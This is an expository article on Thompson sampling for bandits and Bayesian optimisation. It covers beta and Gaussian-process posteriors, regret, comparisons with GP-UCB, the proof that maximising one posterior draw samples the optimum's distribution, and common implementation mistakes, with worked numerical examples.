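# Thompson sampling: choosing the next point by maximising one draw from the posterior

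## The problem of choosing the next evaluation

Thompson sampling is a rule for deciding what to try next when nobody knows which option is best and every trial uses resources. The rule comes from medicine, where the options are treatments and each trial involves a patient, but the options can also be adverts on a web page or recipes for a new alloy. The experimenter takes a probability distribution over how the options might perform, given the data so far, and draws one possibility from it at random. The experimenter then tries the option that would be best if the draw were true. The main alternatives are upper-confidence methods, in which the experimenter tries the option with the highest plausible value.

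### Three adverts

The simplest version of the problem has only a handful of options. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a website that chooses which banner advert to show each visitor, who either clicks or does not. Every advert has its own fixed click probability, which the site can learn only by showing it. The site wants as many clicks as possible over a long run of visitors. Each showing may earn a click now, and it also adds to the evidence for later choices. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine, and they call the options "arms". The objective function, $f$, gives the mean reward of each option, and the optimum, $x^*$, is the option at which $f$ is highest.

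The greedy rule shows whichever advert looks best so far, and it can settle permanently on an inferior one. Suppose the site has shown advert 1 a thousand times for 600 clicks, advert 2 a thousand times for 400 clicks, and advert 3 five times for 2 clicks. The greedy rule picks advert 1. Advert 2 is almost certainly worse, but five showings are very little evidence about advert 3. If the site has many thousands of visitors still to come, it would be worth finding out whether advert 3 is better.

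To calculate the probability that advert 3 is the best, we need a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible objective functions before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the updated distribution. If the prior for each advert's click probability is uniform, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, then each posterior is a beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both parameters start at 1. Each click adds one to $\alpha$, and each showing without a click adds one to $\beta$. The posterior mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

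Advert 3 therefore has a Beta(3, 4) posterior. Its mean is 3/7, about 0.43, but the distribution is wide, with about 18% of its area above 0.6. Advert 1 has a Beta(601, 401) posterior, which is narrow and centred near 0.6. The greedy rule compares only the means, 0.60 and 0.43, and it would take about 400 consecutive showings without a click to bring advert 1's mean below 0.43. So the site keeps showing advert 1 and never properly tests advert 3, even though advert 3 has about an 18% chance of being better.

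The greedy rule can also get stuck when it starts with no data. Russo and colleagues simulated three options with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each. In some runs the greedy rule tried the 0.7 option first and had early successes. The estimate for that option then settled near 0.7 while the estimates for the two untried options stayed at their prior mean of 0.5, so the rule kept choosing the 0.7 option.

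A common fix is to choose an advert at random in a small fraction of rounds. This gives advert 3 some showings, but it gives advert 2 just as many random showings, and if there were a hundred hopeless adverts, nearly all of the random showings would be wasted on them. A better rule would experiment where the posterior leaves a real chance of finding the optimum.

### A function instead of a list

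Now suppose that the options are recipes for an alloy. A recipe $x$ is a list of proportions and temperatures, $f(x)$ is the strength of the resulting metal, and a laboratory can run perhaps thirty tests. There are infinitely many recipes, so almost all will remain untested, and keeping a separate tally for each is useless. Bayesian optimisation instead uses a probability model of a function to search for its highest point when the function can be evaluated only a limited number of times. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) lists materials research, drug discovery and the automatic tuning of machine-learning systems among its applications.

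The search is only possible because similar recipes tend to have similar strengths, so testing one gives partial evidence about others like it. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the example of a network of 46 temperature sensors in a building. Reading a sensor drains its battery, so the aim is to find the hottest spot with few readings. Nearby sensors report similar temperatures, so a single reading helps estimate the temperature across that whole corner of the building.

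The usual prior for such problems is a Gaussian process: a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Two ingredients fix it. The mean function gives the expected value of $f$ at each point before any data, and most authors set it to zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, and so encodes how fast the resemblance between two points fades as they move apart. A popular choice is the squared exponential kernel,

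$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the lengthscale $\ell$ sets what counts as "near". Two recipes at distance $\ell$ have a correlation of about 0.61, and at distance $3\ell$ it is down to about 0.01. A long lengthscale gives smooth, slowly varying functions and a short one gives wiggly functions.

Suppose that the laboratory has tested $t$ recipes $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and recorded the results $y_1,\dots,y_t$, where each result is the true strength plus independent normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior is then another Gaussian process, with mean, covariance and variance

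$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$k_t(x,x') = k(x,x') - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x'),$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k_t(x,x).$$

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the results in $\mathbf{y}_t$. The vector $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ holds the prior covariances between $f(x)$ and the values of $f$ at the tested recipes, so it measures how relevant each test is to $x$. The matrix $\mathbf{K}_t$ holds the prior covariances among those values. Because it is inside the inverse, two tests of nearly the same recipe each get less weight, since they partly repeat each other. The term $\sigma^2\mathbf{I}$ lowers the weight of all the data when measurements are noisy. Far from every tested recipe, $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ is close to zero and the mean returns to the prior value.

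The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a term for what the laboratory has learned from its tests. This term does not include the results $\mathbf{y}_t$, so as long as the kernel and the noise level stay fixed, the laboratory's remaining uncertainty about a recipe depends only on where it has tested.

Thompson sampling depends on the covariance formula. Suppose two recipes each have prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, with a covariance of 1/2 between them and noise variance 1. Takeno and Iwazaki use this pair in one of their proofs. If the laboratory tests recipe 1 once and records a result of 2, the posterior mean of recipe 1 rises to $\tfrac{1}{1+1}\times 2 = 1$, and the mean of the untested recipe 2 rises to $\tfrac{1/2}{1+1}\times 2 = 0.5$. The variance of recipe 1 drops from 1 to 0.5, and that of recipe 2 drops from 1 to 0.875. Their covariance is now 0.25, which is a correlation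 of about 0.38, so if recipe 1 is stronger than its estimate, recipe 2 probably is too. A random function from this posterior must preserve this correlation, so the values for the two recipes have to be drawn jointly.

For a continuous function, the greedy rule is to test the recipe with the highest posterior mean. Srinivas and colleagues describe this rule as too greedy too soon, because it tends to get stuck on a shallow local peak. The tests cluster around the first decent recipe, and the posterior mean elsewhere stays near its prior value, whatever the function's true value there. Srinivas and colleagues also consider the opposite policy of always testing where the posterior variance is largest. This maps the whole function efficiently, but it uses as many tests on valleys as on peaks, which is wasteful for someone who wants only the peak.

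### Regret

To compare rules, researchers need a measure of how much a rule loses along the way. The standard one is regret, the total reward lost by not having chosen the optimum every time:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(x^*) - f(x_t)\bigr).$$

The sum uses the true values of $f$, without the noise. The experimenter cannot compute it, because that would require knowing $x^*$, so it is used only in theorems and simulations. If the average regret $R_T/T$ shrinks to zero, the value of $f$ at the best point tried so far must approach the maximum, because the best of a set of values is at least as good as their average.

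Suppose a laboratory makes one of two recipes in each of five rounds, and its tests have no noise. It knows that recipe A has strength 5. Recipe B is new, and the laboratory believes that its strength is 3 with probability 3/4 and 9 with probability 1/4. The expected strength of B is $\tfrac34\times3+\tfrac14\times9=4.5$, so the greedy rule makes A in every round. Another policy is to make B once to learn its strength, then make the stronger recipe in the remaining four rounds.

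| Policy | True strength of B | Regret in rounds 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (always A) | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Greedy (always A) | 9 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 |
| B once, then the stronger | 3 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| B once, then the stronger | 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Each total is a frequentist regret, meaning the regret for one fixed objective function. If measurements are noisy or the rule involves chance, frequentist regret averages over that randomness. Bayesian regret also averages over the prior. It is $\tfrac34\times0+\tfrac14\times20=5$ for the greedy rule and $\tfrac34\times2+\tfrac14\times0=1.5$ for the curious policy.

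So the greedy rule does better if B is weak, but much worse on average. A method can have good Bayesian regret and still do poorly on particular functions, provided that the prior gives those functions little weight. A frequentist guarantee has to hold for every function in a stated class. For Gaussian-process methods, that class is usually the functions whose roughness, as measured by the kernel, is below a certain level. Takeno and Iwazaki point out that neither setting contains the other, so a theorem in one does not automatically carry over to the other.

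### The two rules

The upper-confidence method for Gaussian processes is GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues analysed. In round $t$ the experimenter evaluates

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t^{1/2}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

the point where the posterior mean plus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation is highest. A point can score well because its estimated value is high or because it is still uncertain. The number $\beta_t$ sets the exchange rate between the two, and someone has to choose it.

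Thompson sampling has no such number in its basic form. The experimenter evaluates

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\; g_t(x), \qquad g_t \sim p(f \mid \text{data up to round } t-1),$$

where $g_t$ is a posterior draw, one complete function sampled at random from the posterior. When the posterior is a Gaussian process, the method goes by the name GP-TS, and the loop is short:

1. Compute the posterior over $f$ from all the data so far.
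2. Draw one complete function $g$ from that posterior.
3. Find the point $x$ at which $g$ is highest.
4. Evaluate $f$ at $x$ and record the noisy result $y$.
5. Add the pair $(x,y)$ to the data and return to line 1.

GP-UCB differs only in lines 2 and 3, where it uses the upper-confidence curve instead of $g$. In a continuous space, line 2 needs an approximation because a computer cannot store values at infinitely many points.

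*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) defines Thompson sampling as choosing each option with the posterior probability that it is the optimum, which is equivalent to maximising one draw from the posterior.

The three adverts show both rules at work on a list. Under Thompson sampling the site draws one click probability from each advert's beta distribution and shows the advert with the largest draw. That is advert 1 in about 82% of cases, advert 3 in about 18%, and advert 2 practically never. Russo and colleagues warn against a common slip here: the draw is a plausible click *probability*, and not a simulated click. For upper-confidence methods, the classic formula for a list of options adds to each observed success rate a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $t$ is the round and $n$ the number of times the option has had a turn. After 2,005 showings the bonus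 is about 0.12 for adverts 1 and 2, and about 1.74 for advert 3. The scores come to 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, and the site shows advert 3 with certainty. (A score of 2.14 is an odd upper bound for a probability, but only the ranking matters.)

In the two-alloy example, B has mean 4.5 and standard deviation 2.6, so a mean-plus-multiple rule with any multiple above about 0.2 makes the laboratory try B first. This is the curious policy in the table, with a Bayesian regret of 1.5. With a smaller multiple, the laboratory never leaves A, and the Bayesian regret is 5. Under Thompson sampling, the laboratory draws "B is 9" with probability 1/4 in each round until it has made B once. Its expected regret over five rounds is about 1.5 if B is weak and 9.2 if B is strong, which gives a Bayesian regret of about 3.4. Thompson sampling eventually tries B without anyone setting a multiple, but over only five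 rounds the delay adds a lot of regret.

### Thompson's paper and its long neglect

Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, published the idea in 1933. He considered a trial of two treatments in which doctors must keep treating patients while there is still little evidence. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, credits his paper with the first statement of the two-armed bandit problem and quotes his view that "there can be no objection to the use of data, however meagre", when a decision cannot wait for more. Trials usually split patients evenly until they end, as they did then. Thompson proposed changing the split as evidence came in. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, a guide for people who run trials, describes his proposal as assigning patients to each treatment in proportion to the probability that it is the best one.

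Suppose that one of three patients recovered on the old treatment and two of three on the new. With uniform priors, the posterior probability that the new treatment is better is about 0.76, and Thompson's scheme would give it to the next patient with that probability. The data are inconclusive, but they still shift the odds towards the new treatment. The old treatment keeps a 24% chance of being used, which could produce further evidence in its favour.

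Thompson extended the scheme to more than two treatments in 1935, but little work followed. In 1952 the mathematician Herbert Robbins formulated the problem again, in frequentist terms, apparently without knowing of Thompson's papers. The word "bandit" was not used for the problem until 1956, though the problem was already notorious by then. The mathematician Peter Whittle later recalled that it had so worn out Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage.

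Upper-confidence rules grew out of Robbins's line of work. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Robbins developed a theory of allocation rules that are optimal in the long run. Jacko traces the phrase "upper confidence bound" to that paper, and Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, also credit it with introducing regret. In 2002 Peter Auer and colleagues published a much simpler version, the source of the bonus formula above, with guarantees for any finite number of rounds. Srinivas and colleagues extended the approach to Gaussian processes in a 2010 conference paper, which gave the first guaranteed rates for optimisation with them. Thompson's rule had no comparable guarantees. Several people independently rediscovered it as a heuristic that worked well, but its performance bounds were still an open problem at a leading conference on learning theory in 2012.

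Qu and colleagues credit two papers with reviving Thompson sampling, because it often matched or beat upper-confidence rules in the papers' experiments. In the first, *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, written at Google, Scott (2010) called the rule "randomized probability matching" and stressed that modern Bayesian computation made it easy to apply to almost any kind of reward. The second was an empirical study by Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li in 2011. Theorems followed soon afterwards, and by 2017 Russo and colleagues named Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the method's users.

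Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that machine learning has taken up Thompson sampling with enthusiasm, while clinical trials that adjust their allocation to the results remain rare and disputed. Part of the reluctance goes back to a 1980s trial of a life-support treatment for critically ill babies, which used a different adaptive rule based on drawing balls from an urn. Eleven babies received the new treatment and all survived, while the only baby who received the conventional treatment died. Statisticians have argued ever since about what to conclude from a comparison group of one.

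## Why maximising one posterior draw samples the optimum

Thompson's trial and the three-advert website both choose each option with the probability that it is best, but they use different procedures. The doctors calculate the probability that the new treatment is better, 0.76 in the earlier example, and use it to allocate the next patient. The website compares one draw per advert. If the doctors instead drew one recovery rate for each treatment from its posterior and used the treatment with the larger draw, they would also pick the new treatment 76% of the time. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, give both definitions and treat them as equivalent.

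### The proof

Suppose the posterior contains only four functions, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The functions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 peak at recipe 2, and the other two peak at recipe 5. The true function is one of the four, so recipe 2 is the optimum with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If a computer draws one of the four using the same probabilities, the drawn function also peaks at recipe 2 with probability 0.6, because the same two functions are counted with the same weights.

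For the general case, let $D$ be the data so far and let $M(h)$ be the location of the highest point of a function $h$. The optimum is $x^* = M(f)$. Thompson sampling evaluates $x_t = M(g)$, where $g$ is the posterior draw. Given the data, the true function $f$ has the posterior as its distribution, because that is what "posterior" means. The draw $g$ has the same distribution, because the computer took it from the posterior. So $f$ and $g$ are equally likely to belong to any given set of functions, including the set of functions that peak inside some region $B$. Therefore

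$$\Pr(x_t \in B \mid D) = \Pr(M(g) \in B \mid D) = \Pr(M(f) \in B \mid D) = \Pr(x^* \in B \mid D).$$

The left side is the probability that the next evaluation falls in $B$, and the right side is the probability that the optimum lies in $B$. These probabilities are equal for every region $B$, so the next evaluation is a sample from the distribution of the optimum.

The argument doesn't require a Gaussian process or a smooth function. It also works for operations other than finding the highest point. For instance, the height of the draw's peak, $g(x_t)$, has the same distribution as the true maximum, $f(x^*)$.

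The argument still holds even though the data include the experimenter's earlier choices, some of which depended on chance. The experimenter made these choices from earlier data and random numbers, so they give no information about $f$ beyond what the recorded results already supply.

The identity also means that anyone who can sample from the distribution of the optimum another way does not need to draw a function. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, use this for problems such as protein design, where there are far too many candidates to search for the maximum of a draw. They train a language model to propose each candidate with roughly the probability that it is the best.

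### Two points

Suppose that the laboratory is choosing between two recipes. Recipe 1 has posterior mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2. Recipe 2 has a lower mean, 0.8, but a larger standard deviation, 0.6. To find the probability that recipe 2 is better, look at the difference $\Delta = f(2) - f(1)$. The two values are jointly normal, so $\Delta$ is normal too. Its mean is $\mu_2 - \mu_1$ and its variance is $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two values. The last term is there because two values that rise and fall together have a steadier difference. Recipe 2 is better when $\Delta$ is positive, which gives

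$$\Pr(\text{recipe 2 is best}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

With no correlation, the variance of the difference is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 and its standard deviation is about 0.632. The probability is $\Phi(-0.2/0.632) = \Phi(-0.316)$, or about 0.38. The laboratory therefore tests recipe 2 in 38% of such rounds, and it never has to compute the 0.38. It draws one strength for each recipe and tests whichever is higher. (An upper-confidence method would pick the same recipe every time.)

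With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to $0.40 - 2\times0.9\times0.2\times0.6 = 0.184$, and the probability becomes $\Phi(-0.466)$, about 0.32. The change is small because the standard deviations are so different. Even with perfect correlation, recipe 2's value would deviate three times as far from its mean as recipe 1's, and would still be the higher of the two with probability 0.31.

Correlation matters much more between neighbours, which tend to be about equally uncertain. If the means stay at 1.0 and 0.8 but both recipes have a standard deviation of 0.6, recipe 2 is better with probability 0.41 when the two strengths are uncorrelated. This probability falls to 0.23 at a correlation of 0.9, and to less than 0.01 at 0.99. The laboratory is then almost certain which recipe is stronger, even though it is still just as unsure about each strength.

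The same formula applies to the earlier example, in which one test of recipe 1 also raised the estimate for recipe 2. After that test, recipe 1 had posterior mean 1 and variance 0.5, recipe 2 had mean 0.5 and variance 0.875, and their covariance was 0.25. The difference has variance 0.5 + 0.875 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.875, so the untested recipe 2 is better with probability 0.30, which is also the probability that Thompson sampling tests it next.

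### Equal in distribution, not in value

Even with this identity, the laboratory may miss the optimum in most rounds. Given the data, $x_t$ and $x^*$ have the same distribution but are independent, because the computer draws $g$ using random numbers independent of the true function. If recipe $i$ is the best with probability $p_i$, the probability that both locations are recipe $i$ is $p_i^2$, and summing over the recipes gives the probability that the laboratory tests the best one. In the uncorrelated example, this is $0.62^2 + 0.38^2$, or about 0.53. Choosing recipe 1 would raise the probability for that round to 0.62.

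The stronger of the two recipes has an expected strength of about 1.16, but the recipe that Thompson sampling selects has an expected strength of only $0.62\times1.0 + 0.38\times0.8$, about 0.92, because the laboratory often picks the weaker one. The peak of the draw also averages about 1.16, so it is too optimistic as a forecast of the next test result. The laboratory should instead use the posterior mean at the chosen recipe.

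$x_t$ and $x^*$ are independent only when conditioned on the data. Over a whole experiment they are related, because the data depend on the true function and the draws depend on the data. As results accumulate, the distribution of the optimum usually narrows, and the two locations are identical or close more often. Russo and Van Roy also use the equality in distribution as the central step of their regret proof.

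### Conditions

The draw must have a highest point. With a finite list of options, it always does. In a continuous space, it does if the functions are continuous and the search region is closed and bounded, such as a furnace range from 600 to 900 degrees with both end values allowed. On an unbounded line, it may not have one. For example, a random function with the squared exponential kernel has higher and higher peaks the further one looks. Russo and Van Roy assume that a maximiser exists with probability one, and remark that their results extend to cases where it does not.

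If several points tie for the highest value, $M$ needs a rule for choosing among them, and the rule must be the same for $f$ and $g$. Suppose that recipe A has strength 5 and recipe B has strength 3 or 5, with posterior probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. A is always the optimum if ties go to A, but B is the optimum with probability 1/4 if ties go to B. Either rule works, but using the first to define $x^*$ and the second to choose $x_t$ gives them different distributions. Ties can also be broken by a coin toss, as long as the odds are the same for $f$ and $g$. Dong and Van Roy remove ties by adding identical copies of a model, so that each copy can have its own optimum.

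The posterior must also be exact, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice. If the computer draws from an approximation, as it must in a continuous space, $x_t$ follows the distribution of the optimum under that approximation. The model can also be wrong. Suppose the laboratory's model gives recipe 2 a standard deviation of 0.6 when a correct prior would have led to 0.3. The laboratory then tests recipe 2 with probability 0.38 instead of the correct 0.29. The identity still holds, but only under the laboratory's incorrect model of the alloy.

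If the objective function is fixed, as in a frequentist analysis, $x^*$ is a single point and has no distribution. The identity then describes only the experimenter's uncertainty about where $x^*$ is.

Researchers sometimes depart from the identity on purpose. In *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Basu and Ghosh (2017) describe the next point as a draw from the distribution of the maximum, but their algorithm chooses a uniformly random point instead in a fixed fraction of rounds. They need the extra exploration to prove that the chosen points converge to the optimum. They also re-estimate the kernel's parameters from the data in every round, and their posterior treats the estimates as exact.

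### When a Gaussian process has a single highest point

For most Gaussian processes, ties have probability zero. The standard result is a lemma from Kim and Pollard's *Cube Root Asymptotics* (1990). *Continuity of the Distribution Function of the argmax of a Gaussian Process* (Cattaneo, Cox and colleagues, 2025) states it for processes with continuous sample paths. The maximiser is unique with probability one if $f(s) - f(t)$ has non-zero variance for every pair of distinct points $s$ and $t$, meaning that no two points have values that differ by a known constant.

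A model with a built-in symmetry violates this condition. Suppose a recipe lists the temperatures of two identical tanks, and the laboratory's kernel treats (650, 700) and (700, 650) as the same recipe. Every draw then has the same value at both, so any peak with unequal temperatures appears twice. Requiring the first temperature to be no higher than the second removes the duplicate.

Takeno and Iwazaki give a more detailed statement for functions on a box-shaped region, with either the squared exponential kernel or a Matérn kernel whose smoothness parameter $\nu$ is above 2. (The Matérn family allows rougher functions, and a larger $\nu$ makes them smoother.) For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the function has a unique maximiser and every other local peak is lower by at least a positive gap that depends on $\delta$. Since uniqueness does not depend on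 $\delta$, and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, the maximiser is unique with probability one.

That lemma is about functions drawn from the prior, whereas Thompson sampling draws from the posterior. With normally distributed measurement noise, uniqueness carries over, because Bayes' rule reweights each function by how well it fits the data, using positive, finite weights. Reweighting cannot give positive probability to an event that had none, so if ties have probability zero under the prior, they also do under the posterior.

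The maximiser can be unique even when the random function is not smooth. *On the location of the maximum of a process* (López and Pimentel, 2016) proves uniqueness for several very jagged processes, including fractional Brownian motion. The proof adds a slight slope to the random function and examines how the expected maximum changes. If a peak on the left can tie with one on the right, an upward slope makes the right peak higher and a downward slope makes the left one higher, so the expected maximum has a kink at zero slope. The paper shows that the maximiser is unique exactly when there is no kink. The rate of change at zero slope then equals the average location of the optimum. Similarly, in the two-recipe example, raising recipe 2's posterior mean by 0.01 raises the expected maximum by about 0.0038, and the ratio of these changes, about 0.38, is recipe 2's probability of being the best.

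The newest result also covers near-ties. Ota (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Near-Maximizers of Gaussian Processes*, considers a continuous Gaussian process with any continuous mean function, which includes the usual posteriors. Let $G$ be the posterior draw minus its mean, and define the distance between two points as the standard deviation of $G(s) - G(t)$. Ota proves that the points within $\varepsilon$ of the draw's maximum form a set whose squared diameter, in this distance, averages at most

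$$8\,\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_x G(x)\bigr].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ the bound is zero, so points can tie for the maximum only if the difference between their values never varies. The result also applies to numerical searches, which usually stop slightly short of the true peak. For Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1, which moves like a random walk with tiny steps, the points with values within 0.01 of the maximum span at most 6.4% of the interval on average, even after adding any continuous mean function. A search that stops at one of these points will usually be close to the true maximiser.

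### Ten draws over three points

With three or more options there is generally no simple formula like the one for two, but it is easy to draw functions and count the winners. Suppose that the laboratory has three recipes. B and C are near neighbours with a correlation of 0.9, and A is unrelated to either. All three have a posterior standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is 0 for A and 0.1 for B and C. To draw them jointly, take three independent standard normal numbers $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and set

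$$g_A = z_1,\qquad g_B = 0.1 + z_2,\qquad g_C = 0.1 + 0.9\,z_2 + 0.436\,z_3.$$

B and C share $z_2$, which produces the correlation. The factor 0.436 is $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$, and it keeps C's variance at 1. Ten draws from a random-number generator gave these values:

| Draw | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.50 | 0.89 | A |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.97 | 1.35 | A |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.08 | A |
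| 4 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.86 | C |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.40 | A |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1.59 | 1.36 | B |
| 7 | 0.31 | −0.75 | −1.78 | A |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.55 | B |
| 9 | 2.27 | −1.35 | −1.19 | A |
| 10 | −0.19 | 1.63 | 2.12 | C |

A wins six times, and B and C win twice each. The probabilities are about 42%, 29% and 29%, so A wins slightly more often here than expected. B and C tend to be high or low together, so when one is high, the other may well be higher.

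*LITE* (Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) describes counting winners in this way as the standard method of estimating the distribution of the optimum. The estimate converges slowly: by a standard bound used in the paper, estimating one recipe's probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 draws. Thompson sampling needs only one draw per round, because it needs a sample from the distribution, not the distribution itself. The difference is even greater in a continuous space. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that little is known mathematically about where a Gaussian process reaches its peak, yet one exact posterior draw is enough to sample that location.

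### Three rules that are easy to mistake for it

The same three recipes separate Thompson sampling from some rules that look similar.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 42.1% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Highest posterior mean | never | tied with C | tied with B |
| Most probable optimum | always | never | never |
| Independent draw for each recipe | 30.6% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

Thompson sampling finds the peak of each posterior draw, and the locations of those peaks over many draws give the distribution of the optimum. The greedy rule maximises the posterior mean, which is close to the average of many draws. Averaging before finding the peak gives only one location and loses the information about where else the optimum might be. In the table, the greedy rule never selects A, although A is more likely than either of the others to be the best recipe.

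Choosing the option most likely to be the optimum does select A, and keeps selecting it until the data change the ranking. With two jointly normal options, this rule always agrees with the greedy one, because the option with the higher mean has a better than even chance of being higher. Both rules would test recipe 1 in the earlier two-recipe example. If the laboratory tested it repeatedly and its estimated strength stayed at 1.0, the uncertainty about recipe 1 would vanish, but recipe 2 would still have a 37% chance of being better, and the laboratory would never test it to find out.

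Choosing the candidates most likely to be optimal is right when the aim is to include the best one in a single selection, whereas Thompson sampling also has to gather evidence for later rounds. Suppose a chemist can send only a short list of molecules to the next stage and wants the list to include the best one. Menet and colleagues show that, if ties have probability zero, the chemist should take the molecules with the largest probabilities of being the best. In their molecule-screening experiment, lists built from estimates of these probabilities included the best molecule more often than lists built by Thompson sampling or from the highest posterior means.

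Drawing each value independently is the easiest of these mistakes to make in code. The programmer computes a mean and a standard deviation at every grid point, draws a normal number for each and takes the largest. This is correct for the three adverts, because under that prior showing one advert gives no information about the others, but it is wrong for a Gaussian process. In the table, independent draws cut A's share from 42% to 31%, because they give B and C two separate chances to beat A even though B and C are almost the same recipe. Menet and colleagues give the extreme case in an appendix. When the means are equal and the correlation between B and C approaches 1, the correct probabilities for A, B and C approach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while independent draws give 1/3 each.

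Drawing each grid point's value independently causes a larger error on a finer grid. Suppose a well-tested recipe has a known strength of 2, on a scale where every untested recipe has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The thousand untested grid points form ten neighbourhoods, and the strengths within each neighbourhood are practically identical. A single untested value exceeds 2 with probability 2.3%. A correct draw effectively contains ten independent untested values, so at least one exceeds 2 with probability 21%, and the laboratory returns to the known recipe in the other 79% of rounds. If every point is drawn independently, there are a thousand such values. About 23 untested points then beat the known recipe in a typical draw, and the probability that none does is about one in ten billion, so the laboratory would practically never return to its best recipe.

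Menet and colleagues explain the direction of the bias with Slepian's lemma, a classical result about normal variables. If no correlation is negative, ignoring the correlations can only raise the expected maximum. The known good region is then compared with an inflated maximum, so its probability comes out too low and the distribution is too even.

They nevertheless ignore correlations in LITE, a fast method for estimating these probabilities, because any unbiased method would in general have to use the correlation between every pair of points. The resulting error was moderate in their tests. They measured it as the total variation distance from the correct distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of points. The error averaged about 7 percentage points for simulated Gaussian processes, 4 for a standard test function,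 and 9 for tuning the controller of a simulated quadcopter. These problems used fairly coarse grids, though, and Menet and colleagues justify the approximation for continuous functions only when the grid is coarse enough.

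## How the choices differ from upper-confidence choices

The example with two uncorrelated recipes shows the difference in a single round. Recipe 1 has posterior mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2, and recipe 2 has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. With $m$ as the multiplier $\beta_t^{1/2}$ in the GP-UCB formula, the upper-confidence scores are $1.0+0.2m$ and $0.8+0.6m$, which are equal at $m=0.5$. Under GP-UCB, the laboratory is certain to test recipe 2 if $m$ is larger than 0.5 and recipe 1 if it is smaller. Under Thompson sampling, it tests recipe 2 with probability 0.38, as calculated earlier.

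The upper-confidence rule keeps choosing the same recipe until new data give another recipe the highest score. Suppose that $m$ is 1.5, the measurement noise has standard deviation 0.6, and every result leaves recipe 2's mean at 0.8. Three tests reduce recipe 2's standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.3 and its score from 1.7 to 1.25. Recipe 1 has a score of 1.3, so the laboratory switches to it. Under Thompson sampling, recipe 2 would still have a 29% chance of being next. The laboratory tries both recipes under either rule, in runs with the upper-confidence rule and in random order with Thompson sampling.

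The rules also treat correlation differently. An upper-confidence score uses only a point's own mean and standard deviation. In the earlier example, recipes A, B and C all had a standard deviation of 1, and B and C had slightly higher means, so they outscore A whatever the multiplier. Thompson sampling picks A 42% of the time because B and C are strongly correlated. Correlation affects the upper-confidence method one round later. If the laboratory tests B with noise variance 1 and the result equals B's mean, the standard deviation of the untested C drops to 0.77, and A then has the highest score for any multiplier above about 0.44.

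### The multiplier and the prior

A poorly chosen multiplier on the upper-confidence bonus can greatly increase regret. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that recommends a list of items, where each user reads down the list and clicks the first attractive item. They tested the standard bonus and versions scaled by a range of factors, and recorded the total regret over 20,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 simulated problems.

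| Problem | Thompson sampling | Standard bonus | Best scaled bonus (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of 100 from 1,000 items | 72 | 1,223 | 115 (0.05) |
| Lists of 10 from 50 items | 183 | 711 | 160 (0.1) |
| Lists of 100 from 1,000 items, wrong prior | 82 | 1,277 | 102 (0) |

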